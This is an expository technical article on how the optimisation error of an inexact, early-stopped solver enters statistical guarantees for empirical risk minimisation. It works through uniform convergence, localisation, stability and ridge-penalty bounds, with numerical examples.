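# Empirical risk minimisation with inexact solvers: how optimisation error enters statistical guarantees

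## Training loss, test loss and a solver that stops early

Empirical risk minimisation is the standard way to fit a model to data. It scores each prediction with a loss and chooses the parameters that make the average loss over the available examples smallest. Least-squares regression, logistic regression and most neural network training work this way. Statisticians have proved a great deal about the parameters at the exact minimum, especially about how well they predict on new data. In practice few people ever obtain those parameters, so the theorems describe a different set from the one they use. *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) gives logistic regression as a classical case with no closed-form solution, so a program has to work towards the minimum step by step and stop at some point. For neural networks, *Excess Risk Decomposition* (Rosenberg, 2018) points out that we do not know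 how to find the exact minimum at all.

### Two risks and two minimisers

A model has a parameter w, a list of d numbers that must lie in some allowed set (often a ball of radius R). Write ℓ(w; z) for the loss of w on an example z. The population risk is the expected loss on a new example from the unknown distribution that produces the data:

F(w) = E ℓ(w; z).

The empirical risk is the average loss on n training examples, which come independently from the same distribution:

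F_n(w) = (1/n) [ℓ(w; z_1) + … + ℓ(w; z_n)].

F_n is the training loss, and the test loss on held-out examples is an estimate of F. The goal of learning is to make F small, but a solver can only evaluate F_n.

Let w* be the parameter in the allowed set that minimises F, and let ŵ be the empirical risk minimiser (ERM), which minimises F_n. The excess risk of a parameter w is F(w) − F(w*), which measures how much worse w predicts than w*. The generalisation gap is F(w) − F_n(w). At ŵ this gap is never negative on average, because minimising training loss tends to select parameters that happen to suit the sample.

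One sample may have several ERMs. They have the same empirical risk by definition, but Brown and Ali (2024) note in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* that their population risks may differ. For example, a feature in a linear model may be zero in all n training examples but not in every future one. The weight on that feature affects F but not F_n, so an ERM can give it any value.

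The solver returns some parameter w̃, and theory usually describes it by a single number, the tolerance ρ:

F_n(w̃) − F_n(ŵ) ≤ ρ.

Any w̃ in the allowed set that meets this condition is a near-minimiser, or ρ-ERM. An exact ERM is the case ρ = 0. The condition restricts only the training loss of w̃, so a theorem that assumes nothing else about w̃ must hold for every near-minimiser in the set, including the worst one, even if no sensible solver would reach it.

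### Slope, curvature and descent

The harm a given shortfall can do depends on the shape of the loss. Four properties matter most, and Chen, Jin and Yu (2018) state them in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*. In the table, ∇f(u) is the gradient of f at u, the vector of its slopes there, and ‖u − v‖ is the ordinary distance between u and v.

| Property of f | Condition, for all u and v | Example |
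|---|---|---|
| Convex | f(v) ≥ f(u) + ∇f(u)·(v − u), so the graph lies above its tangents | w² is convex; (w² − 1)², with its two separate valleys, is not |
| L-Lipschitz | f(u) − f(v) ≤ L‖u − v‖ | the absolute difference between w and z has L = 1 |
| β-smooth | ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ | ½(w − z)² has β = 1; the absolute difference is not smooth, since its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at w = z |
| λ-strongly convex | f(v) ≥ f(u) + ∇f(u)·(v − u) + (λ/2)‖v − u‖² | ½(w − z)² has λ = 1; a straight line is convex but has no curvature, so no λ > 0 works |

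Some of these properties hold only on a bounded set. The half squared loss ½(w − z)² gets steeper without limit as w moves away from z, so it has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line. If w and z both stay within R of zero, L = 2R is a valid Lipschitz constant. The ratio κ = β/λ is the condition number. The function ½(100u² + v²) has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in the other, so κ = 100 and its level curves are long, thin ellipses.

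Convexity matters to a solver because it makes local information count globally. At a point where the gradient of a convex function vanishes, the function has its global minimum, so walking downhill is a sound strategy. Gradient descent (GD) does just this, with a step size η and the gradient of the whole training loss:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇F_n(w_t).

For the half squared loss, the minimum is at the sample mean, and GD with η = ½ halves the distance to it at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient on one example, or on a few, which takes much less computation but is much noisier. If SGD runs through the data once on the same loss, with step size 1/t at step t, the parameter is z_1 after the first step, the average of z_1 and z_2 after the second, and the sample mean after n steps, as Avetisyan, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026) show in *Stochastic Optimization and Data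 Science*. One pass therefore finds the exact ERM. This is special to this loss, and in general a finite run of either method leaves a shortfall.

How quickly the shortfall shrinks depends on the constants in the table. Chewi proves that if GD starts at distance R from ŵ, with no constraint on w and with η = 1/β, then after T steps a convex and smooth training loss is within βR²/(2T) of its minimum. A tolerance ten times smaller may therefore take ten times as many steps. If the loss is also strongly convex, the number of steps grows like κ log(1/ρ), so the same improvement takes only a fixed number of extra steps, proportional to κ.

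Strong convexity also makes it possible to verify ρ without knowing ŵ. The same notes use it to show that the shortfall is at most ‖∇F_n(w̃)‖²/(2λ). A program can compute the gradient at w̃, so it can stop once the gradient's norm is small enough and report a ρ that it has met.

### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who founded statistical learning theory, split the error of an exact ERM into two parts in the 1970s. One part came from the limits of the model and the other from the limits of the data. In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added a third part for the solver. Write F° for the lowest population risk that any prediction rule whatsoever could reach. Then

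F(w̃) − F° = [F(w*) − F°] + [F(ŵ) − F(w*)] + [F(w̃) − F(ŵ)].

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from restricting the choice to the allowed set. The second is the estimation error, which comes from having n examples instead of the whole distribution. The third is the optimisation error, the change in population risk caused by returning w̃ instead of ŵ. Bottou and Bousquet average all three over the random choice of training set, but the equation also holds for each sample separately, because the intermediate terms cancel. It doesn't require convexity or a particular loss.

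They argued that because F_n only approximates F, it should not be necessary to minimise F_n with great accuracy, and the time saved could go into processing more data.

In an example by Rosenberg, points fall uniformly on a unit square. Each point is orange with probability 0.9 on one side of the diagonal and 0.1 on the other, and blue otherwise, so even a perfect rule errs on 10% of points. The model is a decision tree, which divides the square by a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the coordinates. The best tree of depth three, meaning three levels of questions, has error 0.15, so the approximation error is 0.05. The tree of that depth that Rosenberg fitted to 1,024 examples had error 0.176, so estimation and optimisation together added 0.026. Trees of depth eight can follow the diagonal much more closely, with a best error of 0.102, but the fitted tree's error was about 0.06 higher.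 With 8,192 examples, that gap fell to 0.019.

Rosenberg reports only the sum of estimation and optimisation error. Separating them would require the exact best tree for the sample, which a practical solver does not provide. The optimisation error is therefore often hard to measure even in an artificial problem where F is known exactly, and theory has to bound it using a quantity the solver can control.

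The choice of model determines the approximation error, so no solver can change it. The excess risk of the returned parameter relative to w* is the estimation error plus the optimisation error, and ρ enters through the optimisation error.

### Three ways to measure inexactness

"Optimisation error" has more than one meaning in the literature. Bottou and Bousquet use it for the population difference F(w̃) − F(ŵ), which *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) calls "optimization risk". Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, use it for the training shortfall F_n(w̃) − F_n(ŵ), and Chen and colleagues use it for the expected value of that shortfall. Using the population difference makes the three-part split an exact equation. The training shortfall is the quantity that convergence theorems for solvers control, and it appears directly in upper bounds on the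 excess risk. The two quantities can differ in size and sign, so applying a result about one to the other can cause serious errors.

The training shortfall is never negative, because ŵ has the lowest training loss in the allowed set and w̃ belongs to that set. The population difference can be negative, because the minimiser of F is w*, not ŵ. A solver that stops short of ŵ may happen to stop where F is lower than at ŵ, and the inexact answer then predicts better than the exact one. F(w̃) cannot fall below F(w*), so the optimisation error can never be lower than minus the estimation error. Whether stopping early on purpose can reliably produce this gain is a separate question.

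A third measure is the distance ‖w̃ − ŵ‖ between the two parameters. It matters in its own right when the parameter is the object of interest, say the effect of a drug in a regression, and predictions are secondary. If the training loss is λ-strongly convex, a small shortfall forces a small distance:

‖w̃ − ŵ‖ ≤ √(2ρ/λ).

This follows from the last row of the table with u = ŵ, since the gradient term cannot be negative at the minimum. Because of the square root, a small tolerance can allow a much larger distance. With λ = 1, a tolerance of 0.0001 allows a distance of about 0.014, which is 141 times the tolerance. With λ = 0.0001, the same tolerance allows a distance of 1.4. With no curvature, only the size of the allowed set limits the distance. For example, in the linear model with the unseen feature, two parameters can have identical training loss and lie as far apart as the set permits.

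### Estimating a mean

All three measures are easy to compute in the simplest problem there is. Someone wants to estimate the mean μ of a distribution on the real line with variance 1, using the half squared loss ½(w − z)². Averaging this loss over the distribution gives

F(w) = ½(w − μ)² + ½,

where the final ½ is half the variance, a cost that no choice of w can avoid. So w* = μ, and the excess risk of w is ½(w − μ)². The training loss has the same shape around a different centre. It equals ½(w − ŵ)² plus a constant, where ŵ is the sample mean.

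Let n = 100. The sample mean then has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, so an error of 0.1 is ordinary. Suppose the sample mean lies 0.1 above μ. The exact solution has excess risk ½ × 0.1² = 0.005, all of it estimation error.

If the solver stops early with tolerance ρ = 0.005, the same size as the estimation error, then ½(w̃ − ŵ)² ≤ 0.005, so w̃ lies within 0.1 of the sample mean. This means w̃ can be anywhere from μ to 0.2 above μ.

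| Position of w̃ | Training shortfall | Optimisation error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 0.005 | −0.005 | 0 |
| μ + 0.05 | 0.00125 | −0.00375 | 0.00125 |
| μ + 0.1 (the exact solution) | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| μ + 0.15 | 0.00125 | 0.00625 | 0.01125 |
| μ + 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.02 |

The first and last rows have the same training shortfall and the same distance from ŵ, but one has no excess risk and the other has four times that of the exact solution. GD can easily reach either one. Four steps with η = ½ divide the distance to the sample mean by 16. If μ = 0, a run that starts at −1.5 stops at 0, the true mean, and a run that starts at 1.7 stops at 0.2.

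It may look odd that an estimation error of 0.005 and a shortfall of 0.005 can add up to 0.02. The reason is that distances add before squaring. Write a = ŵ − μ for the sampling error and b = w̃ − ŵ for the solver's error. Then

½(a + b)² = ½a² + ½b² + ab.

The first term is the estimation error, the second is the training shortfall, and the third is a cross term. With a = b = 0.1, the cross term is 0.01, half of the total. With b = −0.1, it is −0.01 and cancels the other two. If the solver were equally likely to miss by 0.1 on either side, the cross term would average to zero and the mean excess risk would be 0.01, the sum of the first two terms, but a guarantee for every near-minimiser cannot assume this averaging.

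The cross term also shrinks more slowly than ρ. If the tolerance is cut by a factor of 100, to 0.00005, the solver's error b is at most 0.01, but the cross term can still be 0.001, which is 20 times the tolerance. Bottou and Bousquet describe the optimisation error as comparable in magnitude to ρ, which on its own would be wrong here. However, the excess risk is still at most twice the sum of estimation error and shortfall, because ½(a + b)² is never more than a² + b². The last row of the table attains this limit.

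If only the order of magnitude matters, a factor of two is harmless and ρ = 0.005 is accurate enough. Chewi describes a similar situation in logistic regression with Gaussian inputs. Given enough data, the exact ERM has excess risk of order d/n, and any near-minimiser with ρ of order d/n matches it up to a constant factor. But keeping the inexact mean at most 10% worse than the exact one, whichever side the solver stops on, requires ρ of about 0.000012, which is about 400 times smaller than 0.005.

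The solver tolerance ρ that suffices for a guarantee can depend as much on the kind of guarantee as on its strictness. Avetisyan and colleagues give two sufficient tolerances for reaching a target excess risk ε with an L-Lipschitz loss. The first is ρ = ε/2, with a sample size that grows with the dimension d. The second is ρ ≤ λε²/(8L²), with a sample size that does not depend on d, but it requires λ-strong convexity. With ε = 0.01 and L = λ = 1, the first tolerance is 0.005 and the second is 0.0000125.

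## Uniform convergence: the tolerance is simply added

The tolerance ρ = ε/2 comes from uniform convergence, the oldest general method for proving that low training loss leads to good predictions. The method bounds the gap between population risk and empirical risk at every parameter in the allowed set at once. The bound therefore applies to whichever parameter the solver returns, however the solver found it, and the guarantee for a near-minimiser has only one more term, ρ, than the guarantee for an exact minimiser.

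### The basic inequality with a tolerance

Take the excess risk of w̃, and add and subtract the training losses of w̃ and w*:

F(w̃) − F(w*) = [F(w̃) − F_n(w̃)] + [F_n(w̃) − F_n(w*)] + [F_n(w*) − F(w*)].

The outer brackets compare the two risks at one and the same parameter. Only the middle bracket depends on how well the solver did its job. It is at most ρ, because F_n(w̃) ≤ F_n(ŵ) + ρ and F_n(ŵ) ≤ F_n(w*). Write G(w) for the generalisation gap at w minus the generalisation gap at w*, and call it the fluctuation at w. Then

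F(w̃) − F(w*) ≤ G(w̃) + ρ.

When ρ = 0, this is the "basic inequality" in van der Laan's *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026). It holds for every sample and doesn't require convexity.

If someone fixed w before seeing the data, G(w) would be an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and standard results would show that it is small. But the solver picks w̃ after seeing the data, and low training loss tends to go with large G. The crude remedy is to bound G everywhere. Let Δ be the largest value of |F(w) − F_n(w)| over the allowed set. G(w̃) is a difference of two gaps, so it is at most 2Δ, and

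F(w̃) − F(w*) ≤ 2Δ + ρ.

The version without ρ goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, as Koltchinskii (2006) recounts in *Local Rademacher Complexities and Oracle Inequalities in Risk Minimization*.

The tolerance ρ is added to the bound, not to the estimation error. In the mean-estimation example, the fluctuation is G(w) = (ŵ − μ)(w − μ), the sampling error times the distance from the true mean. It is 0.01 at the exact solution and 0.02 at the worst near-minimiser for ρ = 0.005, so the bound rises from 0.01 to 0.025, which covers that point's excess risk of 0.02. Of this increase, 0.005 is ρ itself and 0.01 comes from the larger fluctuation at w̃.

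### How large the gap is

Bottou and Bousquet consider a model that is linear in its d parameters, with bounded inputs, outputs and parameters and a Lipschitz loss. They use the standard result that Δ is on average at most c√(d/n) for some constant c, so the expected excess risk of a near-minimiser is at most 2c√(d/n) + ρ.

Suppose c = 1, d = 100 and n = 10,000, so that the statistical part of the bound is 0.2. A tolerance of 0.01 raises the total to 0.21. Making the tolerance a hundred times smaller lowers the total to 0.2001, an improvement of about 5%. Halving the statistical part would take four times as much data.

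An explicit version, with all its constants, is the covering-number theorem in the survey by Avetisyan and colleagues. It assumes that the loss is L-Lipschitz in w and that the allowed set lies in a ball of radius R. Neither the loss nor the set has to be convex. If

n ≥ (128L²R²/ε²) [d log(1 + 16LR/ε) + log(4/δ)],

then a solver with tolerance ρ = ε/2 returns a parameter with excess risk at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Half of δ covers an unlucky sample, and the other half covers a randomised solver that misses its tolerance. The proof has four steps:

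1. Subtract the loss of w* from the loss of w. The two parameters lie at most 2R apart, so the difference is never larger than 2LR in size.
2. Choose a finite net of parameters such that every allowed parameter lies within ε/(8L) of a net point. A net of (1 + 16LR/ε)^d points is enough.
3. Apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded terms can stray from its mean. At any one net point, |G| exceeds ε/4 with probability at most 2exp(−nε²/(128L²R²)). The stated n is large enough that these probabilities, summed over the whole net, come to at most δ/2.
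4. Move from any parameter to its nearest net point. This changes G by at most 2L · ε/(8L) = ε/4, so |G| ≤ ε/2 on the entire set. The basic inequality then gives ε/2 + ρ = ε.

The dimension d enters at the third step. The number of net points grows exponentially with d, and the sample size must grow with the logarithm of that number. With L = R = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 707,000 examples for d = 10 and about 65 million for d = 1,000. The solver's tolerance is 0.05 in both cases.

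The same proof works for any solver tolerance ρ below ε, which leaves ε − ρ for the fluctuation. Apart from the logarithm, the sample size then scales as 1/(ε − ρ)². Compared with an exact solver, ρ = ε/2 therefore requires about four times as many examples, while ρ = ε/10 requires only 1.23 times as many. The smaller tolerance is better when data are expensive and computing is cheap.

In the worst case, √(d/n) is the right order. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, quote a matching lower bound for classification, where the size of the class is measured by its VC dimension V, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For any learning method, some distribution makes the expected excess risk at least a constant times √(V/n), even if the best possible rule belongs to the class. A solver with ρ of that order therefore loses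 only a constant factor in the worst case.

But this lower bound comes from distributions whose labels are close to coin flips, and Massart and Nédélec consider the worst-case view too pessimistic. On many problems the exact ERM does far better than √(d/n), and a solver that stops at ρ = √(d/n) could lose that advantage.

### When the training loss reaches zero

The easiest case with a faster rate is the realisable one, in which the loss is never negative and the exact ERM fits every training example perfectly, so F_n(ŵ) = 0 and F_n(w̃) ≤ ρ. Bottou and Bousquet replace the plain gap by a relative one. With high probability, every parameter in the set satisfies

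F(w) − F_n(w) ≤ b√F(w), where b² is of order (d/n) log(n/d).

The permitted gap shrinks as the risk shrinks. This is plausible because a loss between 0 and 1 with a small mean also has a small variance. At w̃ the inequality becomes

F(w̃) ≤ ρ + b√F(w̃),

which is quadratic in x = √F(w̃), namely x² − bx − ρ ≤ 0. So x is at most the larger root, ½(b + √(b² + 4ρ)), and squaring gives F(w̃) ≤ b² + 2ρ.

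For d = 100 and n = 10,000, with constants set to 1, b² is about 0.046, compared with 0.2 from the plain bound. With the exact root, a tolerance of ρ = 0.01 raises the bound from 0.046 to 0.0645, an increase of 0.0185. The solver's error again adds more than ρ to the bound, though never more than 2ρ. The tolerance worth aiming for has fallen from the order of √(d/n) to the order of (d/n) log(n/d).

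A related inequality holds even if no parameter fits perfectly. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, attribute it to Bousquet, Koltchinskii and Panchenko. For losses between 0 and 1, and for every parameter at once, F(w) is at most a constant times the sum of F_n(w), a complexity term that can be computed from the sample, and a small remainder. The inequality therefore covers a near-minimiser without a separate proof, since its F_n is at most F_n(ŵ) + ρ. But if the constant is 2 and the lowest achievable loss is 0.3, the bound is about 0.6 even with unlimited data, which is too loose to be useful for excess risk. For noisy data one has to work with differences in loss from w*.

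### Noisy data and the Bernstein condition

For differences, the variance must shrink near w*. The Bernstein condition requires a constant B such that, for every w in the allowed set,

Var[ℓ(w; z) − ℓ(w*; z)] ≤ B [F(w) − F(w*)].

The condition means that a parameter almost as good as w* on average must also have almost the same loss as w* on most individual examples. Mean estimation with variance 1 satisfies it with B = 2, because the variance of the loss difference is (w − μ)² and the excess risk is half that.

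Van der Laan explains the effect with a thought experiment in which w̃, with excess risk E, doesn't depend on the data. The fluctuation has a typical size of at most √(BE/n), so with a tolerance ρ the basic inequality becomes roughly E ≤ ρ + √(BE/n). This is the quadratic of the realisable case with b² = B/n, and solving it gives E ≤ B/n + 2ρ. Without the condition, the fluctuation and the bound would both be of order 1/√n.

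The condition holds if the loss is L-Lipschitz and F is λ-strongly convex, with B = 2L²/λ. It can also hold in classification, where there is no curvature at all. Massart and Nédélec assume a margin h: at every input, the probabilities of the two labels differ by at least h. If the best rule belongs to the class and h exceeds √(V/n), the exact ERM has expected excess risk of order

(V/(nh)) [1 + log(nh²/V)].

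A fast rate is possible even when the data are noisy. Suppose h = ½, so that the likelier label has probability ¾ at every input and even the best rule is wrong a quarter of the time. With V = 100 and a million examples, the formula gives about 0.0018, while √(V/n) is 0.01.

The condition fails if two parameters tie for the lowest population risk but have different losses on individual examples. Both have zero excess risk, but the variance of the difference between their losses is positive, so no B satisfies the condition. Koltchinskii notes that with several such minimisers his basic bound cannot fall below the order of 1/√n, even though the true rate is often better. Weaker versions of the condition allow the variance to shrink more slowly. For these, Bottou and Bousquet give a bound of order ((d/n) log(n/d))^α + ρ, with α between ½ and 1. The tolerance ρ enters to the first power whatever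 the value of α.

### Local Rademacher complexity

The thought experiment assumed a fixed w̃. A real solver's output depends on the sample, so the proof has to bound G over many parameters at once, and the bound has to tighten near w*. The usual tool for this is local Rademacher complexity.

Let g_w(z) be the loss difference ℓ(w*; z) − ℓ(w; z), shifted to have mean zero. Flip a fair coin for each training example to get random signs s_1, …, s_n, each +1 or −1. For a radius r, define

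𝓡(r) = E max (1/n) [s_1 g_w(z_1) + … + s_n g_w(z_n)],

where the maximum runs over the parameters whose g_w has standard deviation at most r. The quantity measures how well the class can match pure noise. A rich class can find some w whose loss differences line up with almost any pattern of signs, and such a class can also find parameters that look good on the sample by luck.

Without the restriction to radius r, this is the ordinary global Rademacher complexity. Bartlett and colleagues point out that global averages cannot give a rate better than 1/√n, because they include parameters that no sensible learning method would choose. The local version excludes those parameters.

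The proofs use the star hull of the class, which contains every scaled copy t·g_w with t between 0 and 1. This ensures that 𝓡(r)/r never increases as r grows, so if 𝓡(r) ≤ r² holds for some r, it also holds for every larger r. The critical radius r_n is the smallest r that satisfies this inequality.

For a d-dimensional linear class, Koltchinskii's calculation bounds the fluctuation within radius r by r√(d/n). Setting this equal to r² gives r_n² = d/n. The table also lists other classes from van der Laan's guide, with all constants set to 1. The radii are for the prediction functions, but a Lipschitz loss changes them only by constant and logarithmic factors.

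| Class | r_n² | Value at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed function and its shrunken copies | 1/n | 0.0001 |
| Linear, d = 100 | d/n | 0.01 |
| Linear with 1,000 weights, at most s = 10 of them non-zero | s log(1,000e/s)/n | 0.0056 |
| VC dimension V = 100 | V log(n/V)/n | 0.046 |
| Functions of one input with two derivatives | n^(−4/5) | 0.0006 |
| Functions of three inputs with two derivatives | n^(−4/7) | 0.005 |

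### The fixed-point argument

Koltchinskii describes an iterative argument for why r_n² is the right scale. The excess risk of w̃ is trivially at most 1, so we first bound the fluctuation over all parameters with excess risk at most 1. The basic inequality turns this into a smaller bound on the excess risk of w̃, so w̃ must lie in a smaller set. The fluctuation over that set is smaller, and the argument can be repeated.

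In the linear class with d = 100, n = 10,000 and B = 1, a bound s on the excess risk gives a new bound of ρ + √(sd/n) = ρ + 0.1√s, ignoring constants and the small chance of failure in each round.

| Round | Bound with ρ = 0 | Bound with ρ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| Limit | 0.01 | 0.0187 |

With an exact solver, the bounds converge to the fixed point d/n = 0.01, where another round brings no improvement. The tolerance raises the fixed point by 0.0087, which is again between ρ and 2ρ.

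### Carrying ρ through the proof

Van der Laan's proof reaches the fixed point in a single step. His theorem covers only exact minimisers, so the following derivation repeats his argument with ρ kept in every line. Assume the Bernstein condition with B ≥ 1 and a loss of size at most M ≥ 1. Let E be the excess risk of w̃, let C be a universal constant, and let r be the larger of the critical radius r_n and a constant times M√(log(1/δ)/n).

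The basic inequality gives

E ≤ ρ + G(w̃).

Next comes a concentration theorem, which rests on Talagrand's inequality for the largest fluctuation over a class. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w in the allowed set satisfies G(w) ≤ C(σ_w r + r²), where σ_w is the standard deviation of the loss difference between w and w*. Because this holds for all parameters at once, it holds at w̃, whatever the solver did to find it:

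E ≤ ρ + C σ_w̃ r + C r².

By the Bernstein condition, σ_w̃ ≤ √(BE), so

E ≤ ρ + C√(BE) r + C r².

Now E is on both sides. The product of √E and C√B r is at most half the sum of their squares, an elementary case of Young's inequality, so

E ≤ ρ + ½E + ½C²B r² + C r².

Moving ½E to the left and doubling gives

E ≤ 2ρ + (C²B + 2C) r².

Finally, r² is at most r_n² plus a constant times M² log(1/δ)/n. With a new constant C′, the excess risk of any near-minimiser satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

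F(w̃) − F(w*) ≤ 2ρ + C′B [r_n² + M² log(1/δ)/n].

So the excess risk is at most a constant times r_n² + ρ, apart from the confidence term. The solver enters only in the first line, and the factor 2 comes from moving half of E to the left-hand side.

Massart and Nédélec proved a bound of the same form directly for near-minimisers, also with 2ρ, for losses between 0 and 1. They remark that any factor above 1 could replace the 2 if the constant on the statistical term is made larger. In the derivation, moving only a tenth of E to the left side instead of half lowers the factor on ρ to 1.11 but multiplies the main statistical constant C²B by about 2.8. A factor of exactly 1 is impossible in general, because no fixed multiple of the estimation error can bound the cross term in mean estimation.

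Koltchinskii's version applies when ρ is above a threshold that plays the role of r_n². With high probability, every parameter whose training loss is within ρ of the minimum then has excess risk at most 2ρ, and every parameter with excess risk at most ρ has training loss within 1.5ρ of the minimum. Above the threshold, training loss therefore ranks parameters reliably up to a constant factor. Below it, further optimisation doesn't improve the guarantee, and the remaining differences in training loss may be only sampling noise.

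Massart and Nédélec observe that, as far as their bound goes, a solver with ρ = 1/n performs as well as an exact one. This is a convenient default in practice because it can be set without knowing r_n, but it can be much stricter than necessary. For the same linear class with d = 100 and n = 10,000, Chewi's bound βR²/(2T) for gradient descent with β = R = 1 guarantees ρ = √(d/n) = 0.1 after 5 steps, ρ = d/n = 0.01 after 50, and ρ = 1/n after 5,000. The 45 steps from 0.1 to 0.01 improve the rate if the Bernstein condition holds, but the remaining 4,950 improve the guarantee by at most a constant factor.

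### When the class is too large for the sample

All these bounds depend on the size of the class, and if the class is too large, they are vacuous however small the tolerance ρ is. For a loss between 0 and 1, a bound of 1 or more is vacuous. With a million parameters and 50,000 training examples, √(d/n) is about 4.5, so the bound is vacuous even at ρ = 0. Localisation replaces √(d/n) with d/n, which makes the bound larger here because d/n is 20.

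The bounds can become vacuous long before d reaches n. In the covering-number theorem with L = R = 1, losses at two parameter vectors can differ by up to 2. To guarantee an excess risk of at most 1, half that maximum, the theorem requires about 363 examples per parameter.

A model can predict well even when its bound is vacuous, because uniform convergence has to cover every near-minimiser in the set, and some of them may be very bad when d exceeds n. In a linear model with n examples, there are at least d − n directions in which w can move without changing any training prediction, as with the weight on the unseen feature, until it reaches the boundary of the allowed set. For linear predictors with bounded inputs, restricting w to a set of radius R gives a bound that depends on R instead of d. For convex losses in general, the sample size that ERM needs grows more slowly with d than uniform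 convergence implies.

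## Strong convexity: when a tiny training error matters

If every loss is L-Lipschitz and λ-strongly convex, the exact ERM ŵ has expected excess risk of order L²/(λn), regardless of the dimension d. The proof measures how far ŵ moves when one training example changes, and doesn't compare F and F_n over the whole allowed set. The guarantee therefore applies only to ŵ, and extends to a near-minimiser only through its closeness to ŵ. In the worst case, a solution whose training objective is ρ above the minimum has an additional error of order √ρ instead of ρ.

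### Why the exact minimiser is stable

Replace the i-th training example z_i by a fresh one, z_i′, from the same distribution. Write F_n′ for the new training loss, ŵ′ for its minimiser, and D for the distance ‖ŵ − ŵ′‖. By strong convexity, each training loss is at least (λ/2)D² higher at the other's minimiser than at its own:

F_n(ŵ′) − F_n(ŵ) ≥ (λ/2)D²,

F_n′(ŵ) − F_n′(ŵ′) ≥ (λ/2)D².

Add the two inequalities. F_n and F_n′ differ in a single example with weight 1/n, so everything else cancels:

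λD² ≤ (1/n) [ℓ(ŵ′; z_i) − ℓ(ŵ; z_i) + ℓ(ŵ; z_i′) − ℓ(ŵ′; z_i′)] ≤ 2LD/n.

So D ≤ 2L/(λn), and the loss at the minimiser changes by at most LD ≤ 2L²/(λn) on any example. A method's algorithmic stability is the largest change in its output's loss that changing one training example can cause, so exact ERM has stability at most 2L²/(λn).

Stability limits the generalisation gap. The fresh example z_i′ had no influence on ŵ, so the expected value of ℓ(ŵ; z_i′) is the expected population risk of ŵ. But z_i′ is a training example for ŵ′, so the expected value of ℓ(ŵ′; z_i′) is an expected training loss, and by symmetry it equals that of ŵ. These two losses are on the same example and differ by at most 2L²/(λn). Since F_n(ŵ) ≤ F_n(w*), and F_n(w*) equals F(w*) on average,

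E[F(ŵ) − F(w*)] ≤ E[F(ŵ) − F_n(ŵ)] ≤ 2L²/(λn).

*Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2009) established this rate. With L = 1 and λ = 0.1, 200 examples bring the expected excess risk down to 0.1 in any dimension. The covering-number theorem required about 65 million examples for d = 1,000, although its guarantee applied to every near-minimiser and held with 95% probability.

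Mean estimation shows how loose the bounds are. If w and z both lie between −1 and 1, then L = 2 and λ = 1. Changing one example moves the sample mean by at most 2/n, while the bound is 4/n. The true expected excess risk is the variance divided by 2n, which is at most 1/(2n), while the bound is 8/n.

### From the minimiser to a near-minimiser

Strong convexity of F_n puts w̃ within √(2ρ/λ) of ŵ. The population risk is L-Lipschitz because every loss is, so it can rise by at most L times that distance:

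F(w̃) − F(ŵ) ≤ L√(2ρ/λ).

This step involves no probability and holds for every sample. Together with the stability bound it gives

E[F(w̃) − F(w*)] ≤ L√(2ρ/λ) + 2L²/(λn).

To keep each term to at most half of a target ε, we need ρ ≤ λε²/(8L²) and n ≥ 4L²/(λε). The bound on ρ is the stricter of the two tolerances that Avetisyan and colleagues list.

The square root arises because the training loss and the population risk can have different shapes near the training minimum. The training loss is nearly flat there, so moving a distance D from the minimum can raise it by as little as (λ/2)D². The population risk has its minimum elsewhere, or may have a kink, so at the same point it can have slope L and rise by LD, which is far larger than (λ/2)D² when D is small.

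With L = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the statistical term is 0.002, and the bound depends on ρ as follows.

| Tolerance ρ | Largest distance from ŵ | Bound on expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.447 | 0.449 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0447 | 0.0467 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00447 | 0.00647 |
| 0.0000002 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.00045 | 0.00245 |

Making ρ a hundred times smaller reduces the solver's contribution only tenfold. The convention ρ = 1/n was stricter than necessary under uniform convergence, but here it gives a bound 23 times the statistical term. The solver's contribution equals the statistical term when ρ = 2L²/(λn²), which is of order 1/n².

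The gradient test for ρ also works for the distance from w̃ to ŵ, which is at most ‖∇F_n(w̃)‖/λ. It's therefore enough to stop when ‖∇F_n(w̃)‖ ≤ λε/(2L). With ε = 0.01, this threshold is 0.0005, which is a much larger number than the equivalent tolerance of ρ = 0.00000125 but no easier to meet.

### Adding a ridge penalty

Many convex losses are not strongly convex. The usual remedy is to add a ridge penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², which makes the loss λ-strongly convex. The penalty also changes the objective, so λ has to be small, but a small λ weakens the guarantee that carries over from ŵ to w̃.

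Avetisyan and colleagues work this out for convex L-Lipschitz losses on a set inside the ball of radius R, with ε ≤ LR. They set λ = ε/R² and divide the target ε into three parts:

1. The penalty at w* is at most (λ/2)R² = ε/2, so minimising the penalised risk instead of F costs at most that much.
2. The penalised loss has Lipschitz constant at most L + λR ≤ 2L. The solver's contribution is therefore at most 2L√(2ρ/λ), which is within ε/4 if ρ ≤ λε²/(128L²).
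3. The remaining ε/4 is for the statistical error.

Substituting λ = ε/R² into the second line gives

ρ = ε³/(128L²R²),

where ρ is now the shortfall in the penalised training loss. With L = R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 8 × 10⁻⁹. Uniform convergence allowed 0.005 for the same target, a tolerance 640,000 times larger.

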